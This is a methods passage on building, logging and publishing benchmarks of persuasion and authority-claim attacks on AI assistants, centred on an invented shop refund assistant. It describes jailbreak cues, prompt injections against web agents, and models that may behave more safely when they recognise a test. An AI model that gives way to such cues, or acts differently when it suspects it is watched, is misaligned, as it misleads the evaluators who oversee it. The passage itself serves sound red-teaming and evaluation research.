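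### How many requests to write

Miller gives a formula for the number of requests that a paired comparison needs. Adapted to the shop, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_claim/K + σ²_control/K) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest effect the testers want to detect, ω² is the variance of the true effect across requests, and the two σ² terms measure the random variation between replies in each arm. K is now the number of replies per request in each arm, not the number of attempts an attacker gets. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

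The invented results imply that σ² is about 0.112 with the claim and 0.080 without it, and that ω² is about 0.043. To detect an effect of 10 points, the testers would need the following numbers.

| Replies per request in each arm | Requests | Conversations in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 440 |
| 5 | 65 | 650 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

Even with unlimited replies to each request, they would need 34 requests. The design with the fewest conversations uses many requests and one reply to each, but writing and checking 185 good requests may cost more than running another 630 conversations. With only one reply to each request, they also couldn't measure how the success rate changes with the attempt budget. Detecting an effect of 5 points instead of 10 would take four times as many requests in every row.

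Published studies appear to disagree about whether requests or replies matter more. Wang found that random variation between answers usually exceeds variation between questions when researchers compare models on tests of ability. Jordan averaged ten replies to each request, which removes most of the random variation, and found that real differences between requests accounted for 74% to 95% of the variance on eight of nine models. For Opus 5, Jordan's figures imply that random variation would have been larger than the differences between requests with only one reply per arm. Raising the number of replies from one to ten narrowed the interval from ±12.9 to ±8.6 points, and further replies would have narrowed it very little.

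Repeating a small experiment doesn't make up for having too few requests. Jordan tested 25 requests on Haiku 4.5 with ten replies in each arm and found a gain of 11.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 27.2. A second run with the same requests gave 12.0 points and an almost identical interval. Although the estimates were close, neither run established that the technique would work on other requests of the same kind.

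The shop's testers can estimate the variances from a pilot with several replies to each request. They should plan for a somewhat larger variance than the pilot shows, because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. They also need enough wordings of the claim, because adding requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to wording.

### Preregistering the analysis

Many of these choices can change the result. In the shop example, testers who calculated the gap for one, three and ten attempts before choosing a budget could report 22 points instead of 14. They could also wait until they had seen the results to choose between two matched controls or among several rules for debatable replies. To prevent this, they can preregister the study by placing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the main data.

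The plan should name one main comparison, such as the supervisor claim against its matched control with one attempt per request. It should also give the number of requests, wordings and replies, the judge and its threshold, the rules for failed calls and unreadable verdicts, the statistical test, and every comparison that the correction will cover. The testers should say in the plan when they will stop, because if they checked the p-value after every ten requests and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, they would find an effect far more than 5% of the time when none exists.

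The testers can still explore the data after preregistering. If they notice that the claim works mainly on expensive items, they can report this as an exploratory finding and test it on new requests. They can also correct a mistake in the plan, provided they explain the change and, where possible, also report the planned analysis.

A public plan also makes it harder to drop a prediction that the study failed to test. Jordan registered a prediction that Opus 5 would respond to a retreat if it had refused for lack of evidence, but not if it had refused on the grounds that the request was wrong. Two automated raters both labelled 53 of the 60 refusals as citing a lack of evidence, but they did not both label any refusal as citing wrongness. Jordan therefore had no second group to compare and reported the prediction as untested.

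## Recording the model under test and handling changes to it

Even if the shop's testers preregister every step of their analysis, nobody may be able to repeat the study a year later, because the assistant has changed. Providers update their online models, adjust the filters around them and eventually withdraw them. Some offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they do not alter, but many model names refer to whatever version is current. Only one of the nine names that Jordan used in August 2026 referred to a snapshot. Anyone who repeats the tests on the other eight will measure whatever the providers are running by then.

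### The settings that define a target

| Setting | What the shop's testers record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name, whether it is a snapshot, and the service they called | The same name may later refer to a different model |
| System prompt | The full text, including the refund policy | One clause can decide whether a refund breaks the rules |
| Sampling | Temperature, seed and similar settings, or the fact that they sent none | Replies vary more at higher temperatures |
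| Reasoning | The mode and the limit on reply length | Reasoning can use up the limit before the reply begins |
| Tools | Their descriptions and permissions | Without a refund tool, the assistant can only promise a refund |
| Memory | Whether it keeps anything from earlier chats | A claim made in one test could affect the next |
| Provider's filters | Any settings, and every message or reply they block | A block can look like a refusal |
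| Date | The time of every conversation | It shows which replies came before an update |

Jordan sent no sampling settings, so every model ran with its provider's defaults, as it would for most users. A provider can change a default without renaming the model, so testers should record the default values if the provider publishes them.

A low length limit can produce empty replies from OpenAI's models because hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text when the limit was below 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-5 mini returned none below 2,048. A judge could mistake an empty reply for a refusal, so testers should log it as a failed call.

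Open models need the same records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites differences in how the same open model performs when different companies host it. Possible causes include the template that formats the conversation and the host's numerical precision.

### Provider filters and the model's own refusals

A provider may run a separate classifier that stops a message before the model answers it, or a filter that removes the answer afterwards. In Jordan's screening of 7,664 benchmark prompts, a classifier stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. The benchmarks label 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless.

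Combining blocks and refusals can distort comparisons between models. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8%. But the classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Haiku. Counting blocks as refusals shrinks the gap from about 27 percentage points to 9. Jordan separated blocks from refusals using the stop reasons and error codes that providers return with each call.

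Filters can also change a cue effect, as in this invented result from the shop, with 400 conversations per arm.

| Outcome | Matched control | Supervisor claim |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the message | 20 | 100 |
| The assistant refuses | 300 | 204 |
| The assistant grants the refund | 80 | 96 |

Across all conversations, the success rates are 20% and 24%, so the claim adds 4 points. If the testers leave out the blocked conversations, the rates are 21% and 32%, and the claim adds 11 points. The 4-point difference measures how much the claim helps an attacker against the shop's whole system. The 11-point difference suggests that the assistant would be more vulnerable if the provider relaxed its filter, although the remaining conversations may contain easier requests in one arm than in the other. The main result should include every conversation, and testers should report the number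 of blocked conversations in each arm.

Jordan assumes that earlier turns in a conversation can't affect the classifier. That may not hold if the classifier reads the whole conversation. Comparing block rates between arms would test the assumption. Jordan is also inconsistent about blocks, saying in one place that they are excluded and in another that they count against compliance.

The judge's provider may have filters too. When a Gemini model was the judge, its filter could return an empty verdict without an error message, and Jordan then retried with a shorter excerpt. Harmful replies are probably the most likely to trigger such a filter, so excluding replies without a verdict could lower the measured success rate.

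### Why replies vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, and at temperature 0 it always picks the one it calculates to be most probable. Even so, the same prompt often gets different replies, because computers round numbers and the calculated probabilities can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

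Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order in which a processor adds numbers can change between runs. A server processes messages from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can affect the order of the additions for each message. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and one different token can change all the text after it.

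Another common explanation for varying replies is that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) favour this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave identical results. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware between runs, so their measurements fit either explanation. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, a team that runs an open model on its own machine can get identical replies by controlling the batches, which a customer of a commercial service can't do.

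### How large the effect is

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. A judge would accept both answers, so counting distinct texts overstates how much the verdicts vary.

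Yuan and colleagues ran four open models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor number and batch size to measure the effect on accuracy. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points.

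The most direct evidence on refusals is in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four small open models five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

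Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of that model's 81 label changes. For Llama 3.1, the judge was inconsistent on only one of the 643 prompts with identical replies. Larsen's range is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often these models changed their decisions.

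Two other studies also suggest that the effect on refusals is usually small. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found that changing the batch size rarely altered refusals, though the rate differed strongly between models. It recommends checking quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, before batch size. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Varying the draft length changed the safety results by at most 0.36 points, but that test had no matched comparison without drafting.

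None of these studies measured a trust cue. If decisions change equally often in both directions, the changes will mostly cancel out in the shop's average over 40 requests. They matter more when testers draw conclusions from a single reply. A refund that becomes a refusal on a second run at temperature 0 isn't evidence that the provider has updated the model.

### What a fixed seed does

A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws a program makes. Above temperature 0, those draws determine which candidate token is picked, so a fixed seed gives the same reply as long as the probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0 there are no draws, so the seed has no effect. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed addresses randomness in sampling and that numerical differences need separate remedies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* found occasional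 differences across thousands of replies from OpenAI's service, even with fixed seeds.

Teams that run open models can remove both sources of variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the routines increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running open models. The option accepts a seed for each message, works at temperatures above 0, and slows the model by about 34% on average.

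An exactly repeatable reply is still only one of the replies the assistant might give. If the shop's testers used one seed for all five replies to a message, they would get five near-copies and learn no more about the success rate than they would from one reply. They should use a different seed for each reply and record every seed.

### Updates and withdrawals

An update in the middle of a study can create a false cue effect. Suppose the shop's testers run the control arm on Monday and the supervisor arm on Thursday, and an update on Wednesday raises the share of granted refunds from 20% to 30%, with or without the claim. They would report that the claim had an effect of 10 percentage points, when the update caused the whole increase. Running the conversations from both arms in random order prevents this, because an update then affects both arms about equally.

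To detect updates, the testers can repeat a small anchor set of requests before, during and after the study. With 20 requests and 20 replies to each, every run has 400 replies. The testers can treat the requests as fixed because they only want to know whether the assistant has changed on these requests. Two runs would then differ by chance by no more than about 7 points in 95% of cases, and the testers would detect a real change of 10 points about four times in five. The anchor set should include messages with the claim as well as controls, because an update could change the response to the claim alone.

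Comparing exact texts can be more sensitive. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that used such comparisons to detect when a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. But ordinary variation between batches also changes texts, so testers need to know how often that happens before treating a difference as a sign of an update.

In an invented example, testers repeat their study of a shop's assistant after a year. If the anchor set results have changed, the testers can't tell from those results alone whether the assistant or their own equipment has changed. If the judge is a commercial model, for example, its provider may have updated it. The testers can check by also running an open-weight reference model and keeping its files, software and hardware the same. Larsen's records are a useful example because they include the software versions, processor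 type, batch size and reply limit.

| Target | First cue effect | Cue effect a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's assistant | 14 points | 6 points | −8 |
| Open-weight reference | 11 points | 10 points | −1 |

The reference hardly changed, so the judge and the code are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the reference's effect had also fallen by 8 points, the testers would suspect the judge first. But this comparison needs a lot of data. If each of the four effects had an independent standard error of 4 points, the 7-point difference between the two changes would have a standard error of 8 points. Using the same requests in all four tests would reduce that error, as would adding more requests.

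Even a snapshot can't be tested on new requests once its provider withdraws it. If the provider gives notice, the testers can run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. After that, only the saved transcripts remain. Other teams can still rescore the replies in them with a better judge or send the same openings to a new model.

### The two Wharton studies

Results from different years are even harder to compare when the benchmark changes along with the model. In a preliminary study with GPT-4o mini, Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, a gain of almost 39 percentage points. Their later study of three newer models found a gain of 16 points. The benchmark also changed between the studies, so the smaller gain doesn't establish that newer models are less than half as easy to persuade, even though the control rates are almost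 the same.

| | Preliminary study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
| Requests | Insult the user, or explain how to make restricted substances | Explain how to make six regulated substances that models sometimes refused to discuss |
| Authority cue | A famous AI developer said the model would help | A famous scientist asks in person |
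| Scarcity cue | The model has 60 seconds to help | A data field implies that the system is about to restart |

The later study also introduced a three-level score, because newer models often give partial help that a yes-or-no rating would miss. With so many changes, readers can't tell from the two results how much of the smaller effect is due to the newer models.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the preliminary study partly to an easier request, to insult the user, but the published figures make this explanation doubtful. Compliance with the insult requests averaged 28% without persuasion and 68% with it. If half of the conversations used each kind of request, compliance with the substance requests must have risen from about 39% to 76%. That gain of about 38 points is close to the 40-point gain for insults, so dropping the insults would not by itself have reduced the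 effect to 16 points. The choice of substances, the new wordings, the scoring and the models all remain possible causes.

To isolate the effect of newer models, the researchers would have to test GPT-4o mini and the newer models at the same time, with the same messages and judge. Even then, the requests might work better as a test for some models than for others. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini refused five of the six substance requests in at least three of four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only one that often. A persuasion cue would therefore have less room to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance.

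### Targets that recognise persuasion or a test

If the shop's assistant refuses because it detects that a customer is trying to manipulate it, that defence should also work outside the benchmark. If it refuses because it detects that it is being tested, the benchmark will make it look safer than it is with real customers.

There is little evidence on how often models in studies of trust cues detect persuasion or recognise that they are in an experiment. Meincke and colleagues quote one model that noticed the user's flattery in its reasoning, but they don't give a rate. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance was lower when models detected persuasion, but this doesn't establish that detection makes models refuse. Models may be most likely to detect clumsy attempts, which would be less persuasive anyway. Neither the Wharton researchers nor Jordan reports how often models recognised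 that they were in an experiment.

If the provider makes the model's reasoning available, a benchmark can collect this evidence itself by having two readers label each mention of manipulation or testing without knowing which arm it came from. The resulting rate is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The testers can also copy each finished conversation and ask the assistant in the copy whether it was a test. They need to ask the same question about real customer conversations, with the customers' permission. If the assistant says "test" for 60% of the benchmark conversations and 55% of the real ones, it can barely tell them apart. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the testers should look for details that reveal the benchmark conversations are tests, such as order numbers that look invented.

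Neither check shows whether the assistant decides differently when it recognizes a test. To find out, the testers can randomly choose half of the conversations in each arm and add a sentence to their system prompts saying that the conversation is a test. The table gives invented success rates.

| System prompt | Matched control | Supervisor claim | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention a test | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
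| Says the conversation is a test | 12% | 15% | 3 points |

Here, telling the assistant about the test reduces the cue effect by 11 points. A plain statement probably has a stronger effect than a suspicion the assistant forms itself, so this doesn't show how much recognizing the test unprompted lowers the score. If the assistant believed the statement and it made no difference, the testers would have less reason to worry about recognition.

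## Publishing the data and the pipeline

After the shop's testers report their results, other people may want to check the arithmetic, score the replies with a better judge, send the same messages to a newer assistant, or write their own supervisor claims. Each job needs different files. Nobody can check the published rates from the prompts alone, or tell from the scores alone whether the judge was right.

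*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks on language models, names three common obstacles to repeating such studies: researchers withhold their attack prompts, keep their code closed, or rely on commercial models that change. Testers can remove the first two obstacles by publishing their prompts and code, but they cannot control changes to commercial models.

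### Files for four kinds of reuse

Each of the first three rows in the table adds to the files in the row above it.

| What the second team wants to do | Files it needs | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the tables | Every verdict, labelled by request, wording, arm and attempt; the exclusions and their reasons; the analysis code and software versions | Whether the published figures follow from the verdicts |
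| Rejudge the saved replies | Full transcripts, the refund policy, the order records, the judge's prompt and settings, and the human labels | Whether the result depends on the judge |
| Rerun the prompts | The system prompt, the model settings, the code that runs the conversations, a starting copy of the order database, and the cost | Whether the result recurs |
| Build new materials | The specification of the cue, the instructions to writers, the screening rules and the rejected candidates | Whether the effect holds for other requests and wordings |

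Detailed verdicts are useful even without the transcripts. In the door-in-the-face experiment, Jordan had two judges score every reply and counted a success only when both agreed. Jordan then recalculated the effects under four other rules for combining the verdicts. The estimates for eight of the nine models moved by at most 2.5 percentage points. The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash moved by 4.5 points and changed sign under one rule.

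Jordan also calculated the worst case, in which every disputed or missing verdict counted against the observed effect. Opus 5 still gained at least 33.5 points, but the effect on Gemini 3 Flash could have been anywhere from −27.2 to +18.0 points. Anyone can repeat these calculations with both judges' verdicts, but not with only one combined score per conversation.

The second team also needs to know what resources the study used and what the reported figures include. Chao and colleagues report that one attack on the small model Vicuna took an average of 34 queries and another took 256,000. They report two queries for a third attack, but leave out the queries used to develop its template. The shop's reported cost should include pilot runs and people's time. If two people each label all 600 replies at a minute per reply, they need 20 hours in total, which may well cost more than the conversations.

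### A record for every attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature on attacks and found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and that the released code often left out the calculation. They also found that later researchers often can't correct these problems unless the original team kept very detailed logs. They ran new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

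An invented example shows what a summary can hide. The shop's testers try each of five requests three times and record a 1 when the assistant grants an unauthorised exception.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for headphones | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expired voucher | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery fee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late return of a kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price adjustment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

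Six of the 15 attempts succeeded (40%). Four of the five requests succeeded at least once (80%), and one succeeded every time (20%). A paper could call any of these percentages the attack success rate. If it reported only the 80%, a reader couldn't work out the rate per attempt, because four requests with at least one success could mean anywhere from 4 to 12 successful attempts (27% to 80%).

Each attempt therefore needs its own record. In the headphones example, the record would identify the request, wording, arm and attempt, and give the time, model name and settings. It would include every message exactly as the testers sent or received it, the reason the provider gave for ending the reply, and the state of the order before and after the attempt. Each verdict, whether from a judge or a human labeller, would have its own field.

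Failed attempts need records too. Jordan reports that two of the 32,400 verdicts in the main experiment were missing and that one reply across the final datasets was cut off and counted as a failed call. These counts show readers that exclusions couldn't have changed the result. If the shop's testers delete failed calls from the files, readers can't tell how many there were.

### Evaluation software and log formats

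Standard software saves testers from designing these records themselves. Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench library sends prompts to a model, applies a judge and saves the results. Each published record includes the request, the attack prompt, the reply, the verdict and the number of queries and tokens. Teams that submit results to the public leaderboard also state their threat model and the attack's settings, and they must include the attack prompts.

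The leaderboard automatically records the date of each test and whether the model ran locally or through a hosting company. Chao and colleagues found that this choice changed attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points for some open models. That is small compared with the shop's 14-point cue effect, but it could matter to a team looking for a change of a few points between two versions of a model.

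A standard library may not suit a benchmark of trust cues. The published JailbreakBench records have one field for the prompt and one for the response, which is too few for a conversation with several turns, such as a chat about gardening that leads to a refund request. The library's default reply limit of 150 tokens is also far too low for the OpenAI models that returned empty replies in Jordan's tests.

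Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles longer conversations and agents that use tools. It saves the messages, settings and scores from each run in a log, and testers can apply a new judge to an existing log without repeating the conversations. Whichever software the shop's testers use, they should also export the records to a plain text format so that people can read them if a later version changes its log format.

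Benchmarks of agents need fuller logs because an agent's final message leaves out most of what happened. In their benchmark of persuasive text on copied websites, Korgul and colleagues logged the agent's reasoning and actions, timestamps, screenshots, the page text it received, the running time and the token cost. Another team could use these logs to find out why the agent didn't click in a particular run.

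### What five projects have released

Buyl and colleagues say that all their data are available on Hugging Face, and they print their scripted dialogues and system prompts in the appendices. Another team could use these texts to repeat the conversations if the providers still offer the 2025 models.

Chao and colleagues published their attack prompts together with the replies and verdicts. They chose an open model, Llama-3-70B, as their judge. It agreed with human labels 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4. Anyone can keep a copy of Llama and apply the same judge to replies collected years apart, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4.

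They also released the 300 examples they used to compare judges, with separate labels from three experts for each of the 200 attack examples. Other teams can use this data to check claims about judges. For example, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the HarmBench classifier as agreeing with people about as well as GPT-4 does. On these 300 examples, the classifier agreed 78.3% of the time, 12 percentage points less than GPT-4, partly because it flagged many harmless replies. The review's description may still hold for other data.

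The classifier comes from *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. HarmBench released more material after the paper appeared. Chao and colleagues first wrote that HarmBench had not published its attack strings, then corrected this because the strings had been on Zenodo, an archive for research files, since 26 February 2024. A dated list of changes in each release would help prevent such mistakes.

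Korgul and colleagues promised to release their code on acceptance, but they also say they deliberately avoid releasing code that attackers could use directly. Both statements remain in the version published in the conference proceedings, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the release will include all 35 attack templates in working form.

The complete set of templates would also settle a discrepancy. The project's website, *Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, advertises 630 distinct injections, whereas the paper describes 35 templates, each paired with 18 tasks. The website also says that tailoring an attack to the task raises success by up to 600%. The larger of the paper's two overall increases was from 7 clicks to 39, out of 210 runs each, or about 460%. Readers can check the 600% figure because the paper gives the counts.

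Jordan plans to release the requests, the verdict for every conversation and the analysis code, but to withhold the models' replies to prompts from harmful benchmarks. Those prompts appeared only in the screening round, so others can still check the main result without the replies. The plan doesn't mention the replies to the 60 main requests. Those requests ask only for opinions about institutions, and other teams would need the replies to try a new judge.

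The paper contains much of what someone would need to rerun the benchmark, including the system prompt, the judge's full instructions, three complete examples and the prompt that generated many of the requests. Jordan discloses that two of the 60 requests are nearly identical and that removing the duplicate changes Opus 5's gain from 36.5 to 36.4 points. Once the full set is public, other people can look for problems that Jordan missed.

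| Project | Material described as public or promised | What it makes easiest | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | All data, plus printed dialogues and prompts | Recomputing and rerunning | Providers can withdraw the tested models |
| Chao and colleagues | Attack prompts, replies, verdicts, code, judge and human labels | Rejudging | Each record holds one prompt and one reply |
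| *HarmBench* | Evaluation framework, classifier and attack strings | Testing many attacks in the same way | The classifier produced many false alarms in one later test |
| Korgul and colleagues | Code, settings and model identifiers, promised on acceptance | Rerunning the agent tasks | They may withhold working attacks |
| Jordan | Requests, verdicts and analysis code, planned | Recomputing under other scoring rules | The plan doesn't mention most of the replies |

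A public repository can change after a paper cites it. The *JailbreakBench* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists four releases of the library, so a team that reports using "JailbreakBench" should name the release. The shop's testers should number every release and keep the old ones available, even when a newer one corrects an error.

### Publishing attacks without helping attackers

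Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing their attack prompts. The code for most attacks is already public, search engines can find most of the information that the attacks are meant to elicit, and developers can use the prompts to train more resistant models. They also showed their material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

These reasons are fairly strong for trust cues. Anyone can claim to be a supervisor, so an attacker learns very little from seeing the claim written out. But a list of wordings ranked by how often they succeed against a current model would save an attacker some trial and error. In the agent benchmark, attacks that worked on GPT-5 usually worked on the other models too, so a list of those attacks would be more useful to an attacker than the full set of 630 cases.

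The shop's testers can avoid most of this risk by using harmless requests. Nobody learns anything dangerous from a transcript about an invented refund, so the testers can publish everything. But the result may not apply to dangerous requests, just as Jordan's gains on requests for opinions didn't carry over to the public benchmarks. Even if a supervisor's claim gets more refunds, the same claim might not get more help with a crime.

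When a research question requires harmful requests, the testers can redact the dangerous text and publish the verdicts. Others can then recompute the tables but not rejudge the replies. If the testers withhold only the replies judged successful, outsiders can search the published failures for successes the judge missed, but they can't check whether the judge wrongly flagged any of the withheld replies. An independent group could confidentially label a random sample of all the replies and publish the number of errors of each kind in each arm.

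Another option is to give the full files only to researchers who apply. Approved teams can then do everything in the first table, but the testers could favour applicants who are likely to agree with them, or stop responding when their funding ends. The testers should publish the conditions for access and a deadline for answering requests, and ask an archive or another institution to hold a second copy and decide appeals.

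A benchmark could combine these approaches by publishing a large harmless set in full and keeping a small harmful set under restricted access. If the cue effect is similar in both sets, the public results become more informative about serious misuse. If it differs, readers know not to generalise from harmless cases such as refunds to serious misuse.

### When the test set becomes training data

The third reason Chao and colleagues give for openness also creates a measurement problem. If developers train a model on published attack prompts, it may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming more resistant to new ones. Its score on the public benchmark would then improve more than its behaviour with real customers.

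Their own results show how narrow such improvements might be. One widely shared role-play template worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. A benchmark built only on that template would have rated both GPT models as perfectly safe, yet a newer attack worked on 93% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 78% of requests to GPT-4.

Chao and colleagues also report that the success rate of another attack, GCG, on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released its strings. They think safety patches are the likely cause. In their main results, the rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so the fall was apparently on GPT-3.5. OpenAI might have made the model generally more resistant, blocked strings of this type or trained on the published examples, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

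The shop's testers could keep their requests private so that developers can't easily train on them, but mistakes in a private set are much harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that many of another benchmark's 160 "harmful" prompts broke no policy, and they could do this only because its creators had published the prompts. The shop's requests also wouldn't be fully private, since testing a commercial model means sending them to its provider.

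A fingerprint makes a private set of requests somewhat easier to trust, although it doesn't show that the requests are any good. The testers run the file through a standard program that turns it into a short code, and publish the code with their first results. Any change to the file would change the code, so when the testers release the requests, readers can confirm that they are the original ones.

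Marker strings take less work. The testers put the same long, random string in every public file and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it from their training data. This only works if developers choose to filter their data. The string also helps detect training on the files, because a model that can complete it from its first half has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. Failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the requests, since someone may have copied them without the marker or the model may not have memorised it.

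Renewing the test set every year deals with the problem more directly. The testers write new requests and wordings from the published specification, test with them privately, and release them when the next set is ready. Outsiders can then check every score, but with a year's delay. The new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the testers have to run both sets on the same assistants.

This comparison can also show whether a model was trained on the public set. In an invented example, the testers compare two assistants, one whose model was trained before the requests became public and one whose model was trained afterwards. The table gives success rates with the supervisor claim.

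| Assistant | Public requests | New requests from the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 34% | 36% |
| Trained after publication | 8% | 27% |

The older assistant does about equally well on both sets, so the new requests are probably about as difficult as the old ones. The newer assistant gives way 19 points more often on the new requests, which suggests that part of its apparent improvement is specific to the public set. If each of the four rates has an independent standard error of 5 points, the 17-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 10 points. This difference is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, so the testers would need more requests in both sets.

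Renewal also has a weakness. Jordan selected requests that Opus 5 sometimes refused, and the same procedure would select different ones with a later model. The shop's testers should keep the same panel of screening models as long as they remain available. They should also publish the rejected candidates with each set, so readers can see whether the screening has become stricter.

### A release checklist for the shop

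The table covers the invented study with 40 requests, five wordings and five replies to each message, or 2,000 conversations across two arms.

| Item | What the release contains |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Version number, date, licence, contact, and the commands in the order to run them |
| Definitions | The threat model, the success criterion and the attempt budget |
| Requests | All 40 requests, the refund policy, each order record, and the clause that each exception would break |
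| Wordings | The specification, the five claims and their controls, the readers' ratings, and the rejected drafts |
| Transcripts | All 2,000 conversations exactly as sent and received, with times and identifiers |
| Verdicts | Each judge's verdict and each person's label, in separate fields |
| Judge | Its model, prompt and settings, the rules for debatable replies, and its errors in each arm |
| Exclusions | Every failed call, blocked message, retry and unreadable verdict, with the reason |
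| Target model | Its exact name, system prompt, settings and test dates |
| Code | The programs that run, reset, score and analyse the conversations, with software versions and seeds |
| Plan | The preregistered analysis and every later change |
| Cost | Tokens, money and hours of work, including the pilot |
| Private material | What the testers withheld and why, how to apply for it, and its fingerprint |

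Before publication, someone outside the team should try to use the release. She gets the files and an account with the model's provider, but no help from the testers. Whenever she has to ask a question, the testers add the answer to the files.

She first recomputes the main table. The testers reported 316 successes in 1,000 conversations with the supervisor claim and 176 in 1,000 with the matched control, an effect of 14 points. Suppose her run of the released code gives 13.6 points, and she finds that 20 conversations in the control arm ended in failed calls. The testers counted these as refusals in their report, but the released code drops them, which raises the control rate from 17.6% to 18.0%. The difference is small, but a reader who found it later could not tell which figure the testers intended.

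Next, she runs the judge on 100 saved replies and compares its verdicts with the published ones. She then sends a small set of the original messages to the assistant, if the provider still offers the same model. Her success rate should be close to the testers', and the instructions have to specify how large a difference chance could produce.

Finally, she writes a new supervisor claim and a matched control from the specification alone. Two readers who know the specification but not the testers' wordings check whether her messages meet it. If they disagree, the specification is probably too vague for another team to use. The testers fix the problems she found and give the revised files to a different person, because she now knows how to fill the gaps.
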